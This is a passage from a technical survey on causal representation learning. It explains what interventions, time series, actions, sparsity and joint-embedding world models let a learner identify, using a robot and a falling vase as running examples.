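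Steps 1 and 2 are enough to rule out the distance-dependent rotation, which passive data could not rule out. If z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians and the mean of z₁ is shifted by 1, the ratio of the new density to the old is exp(z₁ − ½). With the angle θ(r) = πr/2, the rotation sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (−1, 0) to (0, −1). The density ratios at these two points are 1.65 and 0.22, although their rotated versions have the same first coordinate. The rotation also swaps (2, 0) and (−2, 0), where the ratios are 4.48 and 0.08 although the second coordinates are the same. The ratio therefore depends on both rotated coordinates, and no change to only one of them can explain the new dataset.

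### When the rival swaps the targets

The three steps assume that the rival assigns each dataset to the right variable, but it might instead attribute dataset 2 to z₁ and dataset 1 to z₂. This swap would be a harmless reordering if V₁ and V₂ had no causal connection, but with an arrow between them it could be an error. Ruling it out requires genericity, the theorem's least familiar assumption.

Consider the density ratio between datasets 2 and 0,

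R = p̃₂(V₂) / p₂(V₂ | V₁)

A rival that attributes dataset 2 to its own cause variable z₁ makes R a function of z₁ alone. It also attributes dataset 1 to z₂, which leaves the distribution of z₁ unchanged. So R must have exactly the same distribution in dataset 1 as in dataset 0, even though the true intervention in dataset 1 changed V₁. Genericity says that this coincidence does not occur. Formally, there is a continuous function φ with

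E₀[φ(R)] ≠ E₁[φ(R)]

where the subscripts refer to datasets 0 and 1. Taking φ(R) = R would not work, since both averages are then 1, but φ(R) = R² usually does.

Suppose V₁ is a standard Gaussian and V₂ := αV₁ plus standard Gaussian noise. The first intervention shifts the mean of V₁ to m₁, and the second replaces V₂ with a Gaussian of mean m₂ and variance 1. Then log R has the same distribution in datasets 0 and 1 only if αm₁ = 2m₂, which means the second intervention must set the mean of V₂ to exactly half the value that the first one gives it. Independently chosen settings would almost never produce this coincidence, but they could come close, and the difference may be hard to detect in a finite sample.

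Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on 50 simulated two-variable systems with linear Gaussian mechanisms and 200,000 points per dataset. They fitted four models to each dataset, one for each combination of right or wrong graph and right or wrong intervention targets. In most systems, the model with the right graph and targets fitted held-out data best, and it was the only one that recovered the variables.

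### More than two variables

With n variables, n! − 1 of the possible assignments of datasets to targets are wrong, which is more than 3.6 million for n = 10. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one perfect intervention per variable is still enough under suitable genericity conditions, and their experiment with three variables is encouraging. The result they proved requires two different perfect interventions on each variable, and the learner must know which two datasets share a target.

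The pairing makes the argument much easier. If two datasets come from perfect interventions on V_i, their density ratio is p̃_i(V_i) divided by another density of V_i. The causes of V_i and all the other mechanisms drop out, so the ratio depends on V_i alone. It must also depend on only one of the rival model's variables, so the two variables correspond, as in step 2. The theorem needs neither a genericity condition nor an ordinary dataset, but it does assume faithfulness, which means that causal influences along different paths never cancel exactly.

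Knowing the pairs is a strong assumption. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, proved that for single-variable interventions it is equivalent to knowing the targets up to a reordering of the variables. An experimenter who runs the same apparatus at two settings might know the pairs, but someone who collects datasets from different places probably would not.

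Varıcı and colleagues proved a version in which the learner does not know which intervened datasets share a target. This version also drops the faithfulness assumption. It still requires two perfect interventions on every variable, and it adds the requirement of an ordinary dataset in which each variable's mechanism differs sufficiently from both of its intervened versions. The proof uses the score, the gradient of the log density with respect to the latent variables. Between two intervened datasets with the same target, the score changes in exactly one coordinate. Between an ordinary and an intervened dataset, it changes in the coordinates of the target and its direct causes, which reveals the graph. The learner tries every pairing of the intervened datasets and looks for an encoder that produces these patterns. They proved that no such encoder exists for a wrong pairing.

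The result comes with an algorithm that has trouble in practice. It was tested with known pairs, an encoder of the correct functional form and five latent variables. With exact scores and five measurements, the relative error in the latent variables was 0.03, and the learned graph had 0.12 wrong edges on average. With scores estimated from 100 samples, the error was 1.19 and the graph had 5.1 wrong edges. Setting every latent variable to zero would give an error of 1, and an empty graph would have about 5 wrong edges on average, so the algorithm did no better than these trivial estimates. A larger sample would presumably help, but an identifiability theorem does not give the sample size needed.

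### Soft interventions

Many interventions are soft. For example, Ng and colleagues mention RNA interference in genomics, which alters a gene's mechanism but may leave the gene dependent on other genes. Step 3 of the two-variable proof fails for soft interventions because V₂ still depends on V₁.

The weakest kind of intervention changes only the unmodelled input, for example by making E_D more variable. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that this does not rule out the rival with independent variables. In the vase example, L equals E_D, so under the rival the intervention just makes L more variable.

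A soft intervention that changes how the vase responds to the bump is more useful. Suppose waxing the table changes D := ½U + E_D to D := U + E_D. A rival model can replace D with D′ = D + cU, for any number c, and have its decoder subtract cU. In its equation for D′, the coefficient of U is then ½ + c on the ordinary table and 1 + c on the waxed one. No c makes both coefficients zero, so the model cannot remove the arrow from U. But nothing in the two datasets favours c = 0, so the learner can find the arrow but can't separate the displacement from the bump.

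One soft intervention per variable generally determines less than this. Squires and colleagues proved that in the linear case it determines only which variables are ancestors of which. In a chain from Z₁ to Z₂ to Z₃, the learner could not tell whether Z₁ also affects Z₃ directly.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, object to the assumption of single-variable interventions altogether. It is hard to see how anyone could arrange to change one latent variable at a time without knowing what the latent variables are. For linear causal models they showed that general environments can determine the whole graph, but the variables only up to what they call the surrounded-node ambiguity. A learned variable may be mixed with its surrounding parents:

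sur(Z_i) = the parents of Z_i that are also parents of every child of Z_i

To see where this set comes from, we can make the same substitution as we did for the vase and replace Z_i with Z_i′ = Z_i + cZ_j, where Z_j is a surrounding parent of Z_i.

- Z_j was already a parent of Z_i, so the equation for Z_i′ needs no new arrow.
- Each child of Z_i can recover the old value as Z_i′ − cZ_j. Z_j was already a parent of that child too, so again there is no new arrow.
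- A soft intervention on Z_i becomes a soft intervention on Z_i′, and all other interventions stay as they were.

The new model has the same graph, changes the same number of mechanisms in each dataset and generates the same images. More datasets of this kind would not distinguish the two models, so Jin and Syrgkanis describe the ambiguity as intrinsic and "basically unavoidable" in their setting. They found the same ambiguity for general non-linear models when the learner has groups of soft single-variable interventions. A perfect intervention on Z_i would distinguish the models, because it makes Z_i independent of Z_j but leaves Z_i′ dependent on Z_j.

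Suppose the sliding vase can knock over a glass. If the bump also shakes the glass directly, U is a parent of both the vase's displacement and the glass's, and the learned vase displacement may contain some of U. If the glass moves only when the vase hits it, mixing U into the vase's displacement would require a new arrow from U to the glass, so the learned displacement is free of U. When a variable has no children, its learned version may contain any of its parents, because they all count as surrounding parents. Outcomes often have no children, so this ambiguity could affect verdicts about what caused them.

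### General environments with images

The result for linear models does not cover cameras. Ng and colleagues extended it to arbitrary smooth, invertible mixing functions, and the current version of their paper is a revision from April 2026. Interventions may be soft or perfect and may change several variables at once, and the learner does not need to know the targets. The latent variables must follow an additive noise model,

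Z_i = f_i(parents of Z_i) + ε_i

with Gaussian noise, where both f_i and the noise can differ between environments. (A second theorem lets the size of the noise depend on the parents.) Under a faithfulness assumption and enough variation between environments, the data determine the full graph, and each variable up to mixing with its surrounding parents. The published version claimed a stronger result than Jin and Syrgkanis had, and the revision withdraws that claim.

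The method first finds which variables are connected, then works backwards from the final effects to find the directions. The second derivative of the log density with respect to Z_i and Z_j is zero exactly when the two are independent given all the others, which gives a network of connections without directions. A variable with no children appears in the log density only through the term −(Z_i − f_i)²/2σ_i². This term is quadratic in Z_i, so every third derivative that differentiates twice by Z_i is zero. A variable with children also appears inside their non-linear functions, so these third derivatives are usually not zero. The learner uses this difference to find a childless variable, reads its parents off the network, sets the variable aside and repeats.

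The mechanisms therefore cannot be linear in every environment, because all the third derivatives would then be zero. The number of environments also grows quickly. It is at least

3n + 3·(connections) + (triangles) − 2·(childless variables) + 1

where connections and triangles refer to the undirected network. For one cause and one effect this gives 8, and for a chain of ten variables it gives 56, compared with 11 datasets for the linear theorem with perfect interventions. Ng and colleagues checked their theorem in simulations with three latent variables. In a chain, the first two came out cleanly and the last was mixed with its parent, as the theorem predicts.

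### The conditions in an agent's training data

| Result | Latent model and mixing | Interventions | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | both linear | ordinary data and one perfect intervention per variable | order and scale |
| Squires and colleagues | both linear | ordinary data and one soft intervention per variable | graph known only up to ancestry |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | unrestricted, with genericity | ordinary data and one perfect intervention per variable | order and an invertible function of each variable |
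| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | unrestricted | two perfect interventions per variable, known pairs | order and an invertible function of each variable |
| Varıcı and colleagues | unrestricted | ordinary data and two perfect interventions per variable, unknown pairs | order and an invertible function of each variable |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | linear | general environments | mixing with surrounding parents |
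| Jin and Syrgkanis | unrestricted | groups of soft single-variable interventions | mixing with surrounding parents, at least |
| Ng and colleagues | additive Gaussian noise, unrestricted mixing | many general environments | mixing with surrounding parents |

Every row requires the mixing function to be the same in all the datasets. A simulator can guarantee this by fixing the camera and the lighting. The condition probably fails for a robot that works in several real rooms, because the background and the light change along with the physics. The mixing function also has to be invertible, but a single frame may not contain enough information to recover a latent variable such as how hard someone bumped the table.

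Perfect interventions are easiest to get for the robot's own body. If the robot moves its arm at random during early training, the arm's position does not depend on the scene, though the command may act on more than one causal variable. Using two levels of randomness for the same joint would supply a known pair of interventions. Once the robot follows a trained policy, its movements depend on what it sees, so changing the policy is a soft intervention. Perfect interventions on the bump are also feasible, because it has no causes in the model and any change in its distribution therefore counts as one. Two groups of people who bump tables differently would provide such a change.

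Intervening on the vase is harder, because someone would have to place it at random, independently of every bump and push, and then do the same for each object the robot might affect. An ordinary training log is unlikely to contain such interventions. Squires and colleagues face a similar difficulty in cell biology, where each small molecule would have to disrupt one cellular mechanism completely and leave the others alone. They suggest keeping only the molecules that are selective enough. A robot's designers could filter training sessions in the same way, but they would first need a way to tell which sessions changed only one thing.

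General environments seem more attainable, at least in simulation, where a designer can easily create dozens of them by varying friction and mass between batches of episodes and recording the settings. Additive Gaussian noise is a less plausible assumption for objects that collide, stick or tip over.

The non-linear theorems that von Kügelgen, Varıcı, Ng and their colleagues proved all require continuous latent variables and a positive density for every combination of their values. The vase's fall meets neither condition. In the bumped-table example, V takes only two values and U determines which, so a weak bump never occurs together with a fall. Under suitable interventions, a learner could recover U and the arm's movement as its latent variables. The threshold at which a bump makes the vase fall would have to come from another source, such as a label.

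## What time, actions, paired observations and sparsity determine

A robot's log stores frames in order, with a command recorded beside each one, so a frame from just before a change can be compared with the one just after. This structure, which separate image collections lack, can replace some of the carefully designed interventions that the theorems above require, though only under other assumptions.

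### Before and after an unknown intervention

Suppose the learner sees pairs of images. The first shows a scene, and the second shows the same scene after an intervention on one variable or none. Nobody records which variable it was. All unmodelled inputs have the same values in both images, except the one belonging to the variable intervened on.

In the sliding vase example, D := U/2 + E_D, so a first image with U = 0.6 and E_D = 0.2 has D = 0.5. If the intervention raises the bump U to 1.0, D becomes 0.7 and D − U/2 stays at 0.2. If someone instead puts the vase down at D = 0.9, U stays at 0.6. Each pair leaves either U or D − U/2 unchanged, so the learner can sort the pairs by type of intervention without labels.

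The sorted pairs rule out the rival model with variables U and L = D − U/2 for the same reason that separate datasets do. Putting the vase down at random leaves L dependent on the bump, whereas a perfect intervention on L would remove that dependence.

Brehmer and colleagues proved that, for any number of real-valued variables, pairs of observations from before and after an intervention determine the causal graph, and determine the variables up to order and an invertible function of each. Every variable must sometimes be the target of a perfect intervention, and no intervention may target more than one variable. The decoder must be smooth and invertible, and each variable's mechanism must be a smooth, invertible function of its own unmodelled input. Pairs are more informative than separate datasets because each pair shows what would have happened in the same context if one variable had been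 different. Judgements about actual causes need this information.

Some of the conditions are hard to relax. If interventions are soft, pairs have the same weakness as separate datasets, and the learned displacement of the vase may contain some of U. Identification can also fail when the variables are angles. Suppose one dial influences another, z₂ := z₁ + noise, and an intervention sets either dial to a uniformly random angle. After an intervention on the second dial, z₂ − z₁ is uniformly random whatever z₁ was. A model with the variables z₁ and z₂ − z₁ and no arrow between them therefore fits every pair. Brehmer and colleagues show a similar problem for variables with several dimensions, such as a position in a plane.

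The experiments used two sets of images. One showed a 3D object under coloured light, with three causal variables and six causal graphs. The other showed a simulated robot arm that could press touch-sensitive lights, some of which made others more likely to come on. The method's disentanglement score, which is 1 when each learned variable tracks a single true one, was 0.99 on the first set and 0.97 on the second. A similar network that modelled the variables as independent scored 0.82 and 0.34. An earlier version of the method, which learned an explicit graph alongside the variables, tended to get stuck on wrong graphs, although the same theorem applied to it.

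The method worked reliably only when the lights had a continuous brightness. It had difficulty separating the variables when the lights were either on or off. In separate tests on synthetic data, accuracy declined beyond about ten variables.

Brehmer and colleagues connect their theorem to the question of what makes a variable causal. On one view, causal variables are the aspects of a system that someone can intervene on. If so, observing the effects of interventions might be enough to find them, and the theorem partly confirms this. But the theorem assumes that each intervention changes one variable, so the available interventions already determine which variables there are to find.

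### How the past separates the present

Consecutive video frames are not quite such pairs, because variables that nobody acted on can also change between frames, as Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*. Results for time series use these changes as information instead.

They usually assume that the latent variables at time t are independent of one another given the state at time t − 1. Suppose a rival model with latents ẑ also satisfies this assumption and fits the data. Then

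log q(ẑ_t | past) = Σ_k log p(z_{k,t} | past) + log |det J|

where J holds the derivatives of the true latents with respect to the rival's.

1. The rival's latents are independent given the past, so the left side is a sum of terms that each involve one ẑ_i. Differentiating by two different rival latents, ẑ_i and ẑ_j, gives zero.
2. The volume term on the right does not depend on the past. Subtracting the equation for one past state from the equation for another removes it.
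3. What remains is a weighted sum of the products (∂z_k/∂ẑ_i)(∂z_k/∂ẑ_j) and the second derivatives ∂²z_k/∂ẑ_i∂ẑ_j. The weights depend on how the past changes the distribution of each z_k.
4. If different pasts change these weights in enough independent ways, the sum can always be zero only if every product is zero. Each true latent then depends on just one of the rival's.

This is the idea behind TDRL, a 2022 result by Weiran Yao and others. The requirement in step 4 is called sufficient variability, and it can fail in an ordinary case, where the past only shifts the mean of the next state and the noise is Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. Rotating all the latents then leaves them independent given the past, so the order of the frames does not help rule out the rotation.

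The rotated latents no longer fit the model if the past also changes the noise variance of each latent separately. For example, suppose two latents have noise variances of 1 and 1 after one past state, and 4 and 1 after another. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives latents with covariance 0 in the first case and (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the second, so the rotated latents are not independent given the past, as the model requires.

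Whether the assumption that variables don't affect each other within a time step holds depends on the frame rate. A bump can topple a vase between two frames of a slow camera, and the latents for the bump and the vase would then be dependent even given the previous frame.

### Mechanisms that change gradually

TDRL and its successors let the mechanisms differ between a fixed set of domains, for example a waxed table and an unwaxed one. Wax wears off gradually, however. Fan, Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *TRACE*, model such a change as a moving mixture of a few basic mechanisms:

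W(t) = Σ_k α_k(t) W^(k)

Each matrix W^(k) contains the strengths of the causal influences under one basic mechanism. The weights α_k(t) are non-negative and sum to 1. If a bump's effect on the vase is 0.5 per unit on the plain table and 1 per unit on the waxed one, weights of 0.6 on the plain mechanism and 0.4 on the waxed one give an effect of 0.7 per unit.

The training data must include labelled trajectories from each basic mechanism acting alone. From these the system learns one encoder and a separate predictor for each mechanism. On a new trajectory, it measures how far the latent state has moved from its average under a baseline mechanism, then uses least squares to find the weights that best explain the shift. The error can be large if two mechanisms shift the latents in nearly the same direction. Assuming that the weights vary smoothly improves the estimate, because neighbouring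 frames then provide information about each other. If the total change in the weights is fixed, making the trajectory eight times as long reduces the mean squared error from noise to about a quarter. An approximation error remains, and it grows with the difference between the mechanisms.

Fan and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.99 between recovered and true weights. Their condition for recovery allows at most one more mechanism than there are latents, though recovery sometimes works beyond that limit. Their theorem requires identifiable latents, so its conditions must exclude the Gaussian noise that permits rotations.

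Recovering α(t) matters for judging actual causes because the judgement concerns a particular moment. Whether the vase would have fallen after a weaker bump depends on how slippery the table was at the time. A model that has learned only the average slipperiness can get this wrong even if its variables are correct.

### Actions with known targets

A robot's commands are a further source of information. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022), in *CITRIS*, assume that the log records which causal variables were intervened on at each step, but not the values they were set to. Interventions may be soft and may hit several variables at once. The learner assigns each latent coordinate to one causal variable and fits a predictor of the form

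p(z_{t+1} | z_t, I_{t+1}) = ∏_i p(z_{i,t+1} | z_t, I_{i,t+1})

Here I_i is 1 if variable i is a target and 0 otherwise, and z_i is the group of coordinates assigned to variable i. An extra group, for which I is always 0, holds whatever the interventions do not affect. The prediction of each group uses no target but its own, so a coordinate that mixes two variables would be predicted worse than it could be. The theorem requires that no variable's target can be worked out from another's. Unlike the result for pairs, it allows a causal variable to have several dimensions, which are recovered as a block.

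Lippe and colleagues' method can recover only the part of a variable that the interventions change. In their example, a ball moves inside one of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the other box but keeps its position relative to the walls. Although we might think of the ball's horizontal position as one variable, the method recovers only which box the ball is in, and puts the position within the box in the extra group. If the interventions also changed the position within the box, the method would recover the full position. The range of interventions therefore affects which events could be candidate causes.

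On rendered scenes of a teapot, the version of CITRIS built on a pretrained autoencoder recovered the causal variables with an average R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The best baseline reached 0.78. In a version trained from scratch, removing a small auxiliary network that predicts the intervention targets cut R² from 0.96 to 0.79, although that network is not part of the theorem. These scenes were favourable because every variable received perfect interventions at random. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), CITRIS failed to recover the true variables of a physical apparatus.

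CITRIS also assumes that variables do not affect one another within a time step. A successor, iCITRIS, allows such effects but needs perfect interventions, as *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains.

### Two objects on one tray

A robot pushes a tray that carries a vase and a cup. Let q₁ and q₂ be their positions, and let a push of size a move both:

q₁ ← q₁ + a + e₁
q₂ ← q₂ + a + e₂

The wobbles e₁ and e₂ are independent standard Gaussians. Now define

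s = (q₁ + q₂)/√2
d = (q₁ − q₂)/√2

and substitute:

s ← s + √2·a + e_s
d ← d + e_d

The new wobbles e_s and e_d are also independent standard Gaussians. For any sequence of pushes, a model whose latents are s and d, or any other rotation of the two positions, predicts every frame as well as a model whose latents are the positions themselves. Each action, whether doing nothing, pushing gently or pushing hard, moves the vase exactly as far as the cup, so these actions cannot separate them. Lippe and colleagues prove more generally that two variables may be impossible to tell apart if they are always intervened on together.

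They might still be separable if the wobbles were not Gaussian, because the argument from past states could then apply. They might also be separable if the robot learned to move the vase alone. Under CITRIS, the log would then record only one variable as a target, but s and d would both change, so neither could be the variable that was left alone.

BISCUIT, a method that Lippe and others published in 2023, can be used when the log has no such records. It assumes that each variable has an unknown on–off switch for whether the agent is interacting with it, and that each switch has its own pattern across actions. For n variables, it needs at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 actions.

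We can derive this number by counting. With m actions, each variable has a pattern of m zeros and ones. The pattern can't be constant, because the actions would then carry no information about the variable. Two variables also can't have opposite patterns, because each pattern would then determine the other. This leaves 2^(m−1) − 1 usable patterns, so four actions could be enough for 7 variables and ten for 511.

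Distinct patterns alone are not enough to identify the variables. Suppose the tray robot can do nothing, push the tray, or move the vase alone. The vase responds to both of the last two actions, and the cup responds only to the push. But the rotated variables also have distinct patterns, because s responds to both of those actions and d responds only to moving the vase. A theorem of this type therefore has to assume something more about how the responses vary.

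### Few dependencies

Lachapelle and others proposed in 2022 that the learner should prefer models in which each action affects few latents and each latent depends on few others. Mixing latents together usually adds dependencies. For example, an action that moves only the vase changes every learned coordinate that depends on the vase's position. Choosing the model with the fewest dependencies removes the mixture, provided that the true model is the sparsest one and the effects vary enough.

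For the tray, we can count the arrows from actions to latents:

| Available actions | Arrows to vase and cup | Arrows to s and d |
|---|---|---|
| push the tray | 2 | 1 |
| push the tray, move the vase | 3 | 3 |
| push the tray, move the vase, move the cup | 4 | 5 |

With pushes alone, a learner that minimises arrows would choose the wrong variables, because the push changes only s. Adding an action on the vase gives the two models the same number of arrows, and the model with the true positions has fewer only when there is also an action on the cup. This agrees with Lachapelle and others' condition that, for each latent, no other latent is affected by all the actions that affect it. The second row fails this condition because the only action that affects the cup also affects the vase.

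The approach works without a record of the targets, but only if the world is sparse in the variables we care about. Whether it is sparse depends partly on the coordinates. If positions are measured relative to the robot's body, every step the robot takes changes the position of every object in the room.

### Recovering only what a task needs

A robot that fetches cups might not need to recover every latent variable. In *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask when a learner can recover just the latents that matter for its tasks. They allow any smooth, invertible decoder and any distribution of latents, and they require no interventions, but the tasks must be observed or inferred separately.

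Let u be the function from the latents to the tasks. Each task depends on some latents and not on others, which shows up as non-zero and zero entries in the matrix of u's derivatives. If the data contain enough variation, a rival model that fits them cannot lose any of the true dependencies, but it can add spurious ones. Without further constraints, Zheng and colleagues can guarantee only that the learned set of relevant latents is at least as large as the true set. If the learned model must also have no more dependencies in total than the true one, the extra ones disappear. For each task k, the learned latents are then

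ŝ_k = h_k(s_k)

where s_k is the group of latents that truly matter for the task and h_k is an invertible function. In simulations in which a fifth of the latents were relevant, the learned group captured most of the information in the relevant latents and little from the others.

This result is useful for planning, but it leaves two gaps for judging side effects. First, a side effect is, almost by definition, something the task does not depend on. If a robot's task is to fetch a cup, the vase on the next table is irrelevant, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any latent that represents the vase. The representation might omit the vase or blend it with the lighting without any loss on the task.

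A designer could respond by making "keep the vase intact" a task too. The vase, the bump and the robot's arm might then all be relevant. The second gap is that the theorem recovers relevant latents only as a group, and h_k may mix them freely. To decide whether the bump or the robot's movement caused the fall, we need to vary one and hold the other fixed, which requires separating the variables within the group. Using several tasks can help. If one task depends on the arm and the bump, another depends on the arm and the cup, and the same relabelling works for both, then the latent shared by both tasks can depend only on the arm, as long as the variables can vary freely. But someone would have to choose the tasks for this purpose.

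### Recovery without causal interventions

Yao and colleagues argue that many of these results share a structure that is not specifically causal. They assume that some group of latents has a property in common across certain observations. For example, the latents might have equal values in paired images or equal distributions in separate datasets. If the encoder keeps all the information in that group and the learned group has the same property, the encoder recovers the group up to mixing within it. Yao and colleagues show that 30 published identification results are special cases. Latents without such a property cannot be recovered in general, but they can be if they are independent of the recovered latents and the encoder is invertible.

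To test how much causality matters, Yao and colleagues constructed what they call a "nintervention" on a chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃. It replaces z₂ with a new random value, but z₃ still depends on the old one. No real intervention works like this, because changing a cause should change its effects. But a nintervention still changes the distribution of one variable and leaves the others alone, and Yao and colleagues argue that existing methods for interventional data need only this kind of invariance to find the variables.

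Yao and colleagues tested the approach on videos of ants, where the goal was to estimate how exposure to a chemical affects grooming. Adding a penalty for errors that differed between experiments reduced the bias in the estimate from 100% of the true effect to 20%, but increasing the penalty further eventually made the predictions worse.

Their result weakens the link that Brehmer and colleagues drew between being a causal variable and being open to intervention, since a learner can recover the right variables from changes that are not interventions. It also means that recovering the variables does not determine the causal model. In the chain, a learner that treated the nintervention as a real intervention would conclude that z₂ has no effect on z₃, because z₃ did not change when z₂ did. Finding the arrows requires the additional assumption that the changes in the data were interventions.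 A robot could therefore have separate latents for the bump, its arm and the vase, and still be wrong about which affects which.

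## What joint-embedding world models recover

The theorems above mostly concern models that reproduce the distribution of the observations. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) such as LeWorldModel only has to predict its own encodings, so we need a separate argument to show what those encodings contain.

The first such argument concerns LeJEPA, a training method that Balestriero and LeCun proposed in 2025 and whose Gaussian regulariser LeWorldModel uses. LeJEPA has no predictor. It takes pairs of related observations, such as two nearby video frames, and pulls their encodings together while keeping the overall distribution of encodings Gaussian. Let z and z′ be the true latents in the two frames, and let h be the camera followed by the encoder, so that h(z) is the encoding of the first frame. If the regulariser works perfectly, training solves

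minimise E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² subject to h(z) ~ N(0, I)

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that in one kind of world, every solution is a rotation or reflection of the true latents.

### How alignment penalises non-linearity

In this world the N latents are independent standard Gaussians, and each one changes between frames by the same rule:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

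Here η is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The encoding also has N dimensions. The proof has four steps.

1. Every coordinate of the encoding has variance 1, so the loss equals 2N − 2 Σ_i E[h_i(z′)h_i(z)]. Minimising the distance between the two encodings therefore means maximising their correlation.
2. Any function of Gaussian variables with mean zero and finite variance is a sum of uncorrelated pieces called Hermite polynomials. The pieces of degree 1 are the latents themselves, those of degree 2 include z₁² − 1 and z₁z₂, and so on.
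3. A piece of degree d has correlation ρ^d between the two frames. For degree 2, the average of z′² − 1 given z is ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1, which is ρ²(z² − 1).
4. If w_d is the share of h_i's variance that comes from degree d, the correlation of h_i is w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …, which is at most ρ and reaches ρ only when w₁ = 1. The best encoder is therefore linear, h(z) = Qz, and the constraint on its distribution makes Q orthogonal.

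For example, if ρ = 0.9, a linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9. A coordinate that gets a fifth of its variance from a cubic piece has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.729 = 0.866.

The distance-dependent rotation that could not be ruled out from passive images is non-linear, so this penalty applies to it. Klindt and colleagues used such a rotation as one of their test cases, and LeJEPA undid it. A fixed rotation incurs no penalty, so the theorem guarantees recovery only up to a fixed rotation.

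Real training never reaches the exact minimum. Suppose the loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the covariance of the encodings is within ε of the identity. Klindt and colleagues proved that some orthogonal Q then satisfies

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

The denominator comes from the difference between the linear correlation ρ and the quadratic correlation ρ². When ρ is close to 1, the two are nearly equal and the bound is weak. With ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.06 for ρ = 0.9 but 0.76 for ρ = 0.99. Frames taken very close together therefore require much more exact training.

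### Why the latents have to be Gaussian

If the encodings are exactly Gaussian and a rotation of the latents, the latents must also be Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues proved a stronger converse, which requires only that the learned encodings have identity covariance. They considered worlds where the latents are independent, both frames have the same distribution, and each latent is a function of its previous value plus noise. Within this class, Gaussian latents are the only ones for which every optimal encoder is linear.

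The argument concerns the feature φ of a latent that changes most slowly. For a diffusion with constant noise and latent density p, this feature satisfies, up to scaling,

φ″ + (log p)′ φ′ = −λφ

If φ is a straight line, φ″ is zero and φ′ is constant. Then (log p)′ must also be a straight line, so log p is quadratic and p is Gaussian. For any other density, the slowest feature still increases or decreases with the latent, but along a curve.

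This is the opposite of linear ICA, which cannot separate Gaussian variables. Both cases involve the same symmetry. Gaussian latents allow LeJEPA to rule out every non-linear distortion but leave the rotation undetermined.

Klindt and colleagues argue that Gaussian latents are plausible because many quantities relevant to a task are sums of many small influences. They acknowledge that this is an argument rather than evidence. The argument seems weak for objects on a table, whose positions have hard limits and often don't change at all.

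### What a rotation costs a planner

Klindt and colleagues proved that planning over the learned latents gives the same plan and the same expected cost as planning over the true ones if h(z) = Qz, the planner has the correct transitions in the rotated coordinates, and the costs do not change under rotation.

The formal condition requires a state's cost to stay the same under any rotation, so the cost can depend only on the state's distance from the origin. LeWorldModel's planning cost is instead the distance to an encoded goal image, but the argument extends to it because rotating the state and the goal together preserves the distance between them.

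A designer who wants to penalize only the vase's displacement, however, has to know which direction in the learned coordinates corresponds to the vase, which means knowing at least one row of Q. Judgments about actual causes also refer to individual variables, so the planning theorem does not cover them.

### From random samples to a trained policy

Recovery was almost perfect in simulations that satisfied the assumptions. Klindt and colleagues measured it by R², the share of the true latents' variance that a linear readout of the encoding explains. R² stayed above 0.999 for up to 2,048 latents, compared with about 0.77 for a linear readout of the raw observations. At 4,096 latents it dropped to 0.66, and a larger batch size restored it to 0.999. The encoder's architecture matched the simulated mixing function, so these runs test the objective and the optimiser but not whether an ordinary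 network can recover the latents from camera images.

A harder test used images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When the researchers sampled the joint angles from the Gaussian process that the theorem assumes, R² was 0.95 with ρ at 0.9 or above. When they trained the same encoder on frames from a trained policy instead, a linear function of the joint angles explained at most 50% of the encoding's variance. Readouts of the individual angles were sometimes much better, as the next table shows. A negative R² means the readout did worse than guessing the average.

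| Frames apart | ρ, joint 1 | ρ, joint 2 | ρ² for joint 1 | R² of encoding from angles | R² of joint 1 from encoding | R² of joint 2 from encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.994 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.981 | 0.963 | 0.962 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.915 | 0.863 | 0.837 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

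Klindt and colleagues note that these data violate several assumptions. The angles are not Gaussian, the joints have limits, and the two joints move at different speeds. The unequal speeds may explain the top rows. A quadratic function of joint 1 has correlation ρ² between frames. At short separations this is higher than the correlation of joint 2 itself, so the objective may favour a distorted copy of joint 1 over joint 2. At separations of about 16 frames or more, the order reverses and joint 2 is much easier to read out. The other violations could explain why recovery remains well below that in the Gaussian case.

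The training data also affected planning. Over 30 pairs of starting and goal positions, plans from the encoder trained on Gaussian samples were statistically indistinguishable from plans made with the true angles. Plans from the encoder trained on policy data were worse. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data with something close to a random walk.

### Adding actions

LeJEPA's theorem leaves open what a model learns about the effects of actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, consider latents that follow

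z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + noise

where a_t is the recorded action and everything is Gaussian. The learner trains an encoder h together with a predictor F that sees the current encoding and the action. The latents no longer have to evolve separately, since A can contain influences between them. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under two conditions, every global optimum has

h(z) = Qz and F(h(z), a) = Q(Az + Ba)

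with the same rotation Q in both. The predictor then gives the correct average next state for every action, including actions that the policy would rarely take.

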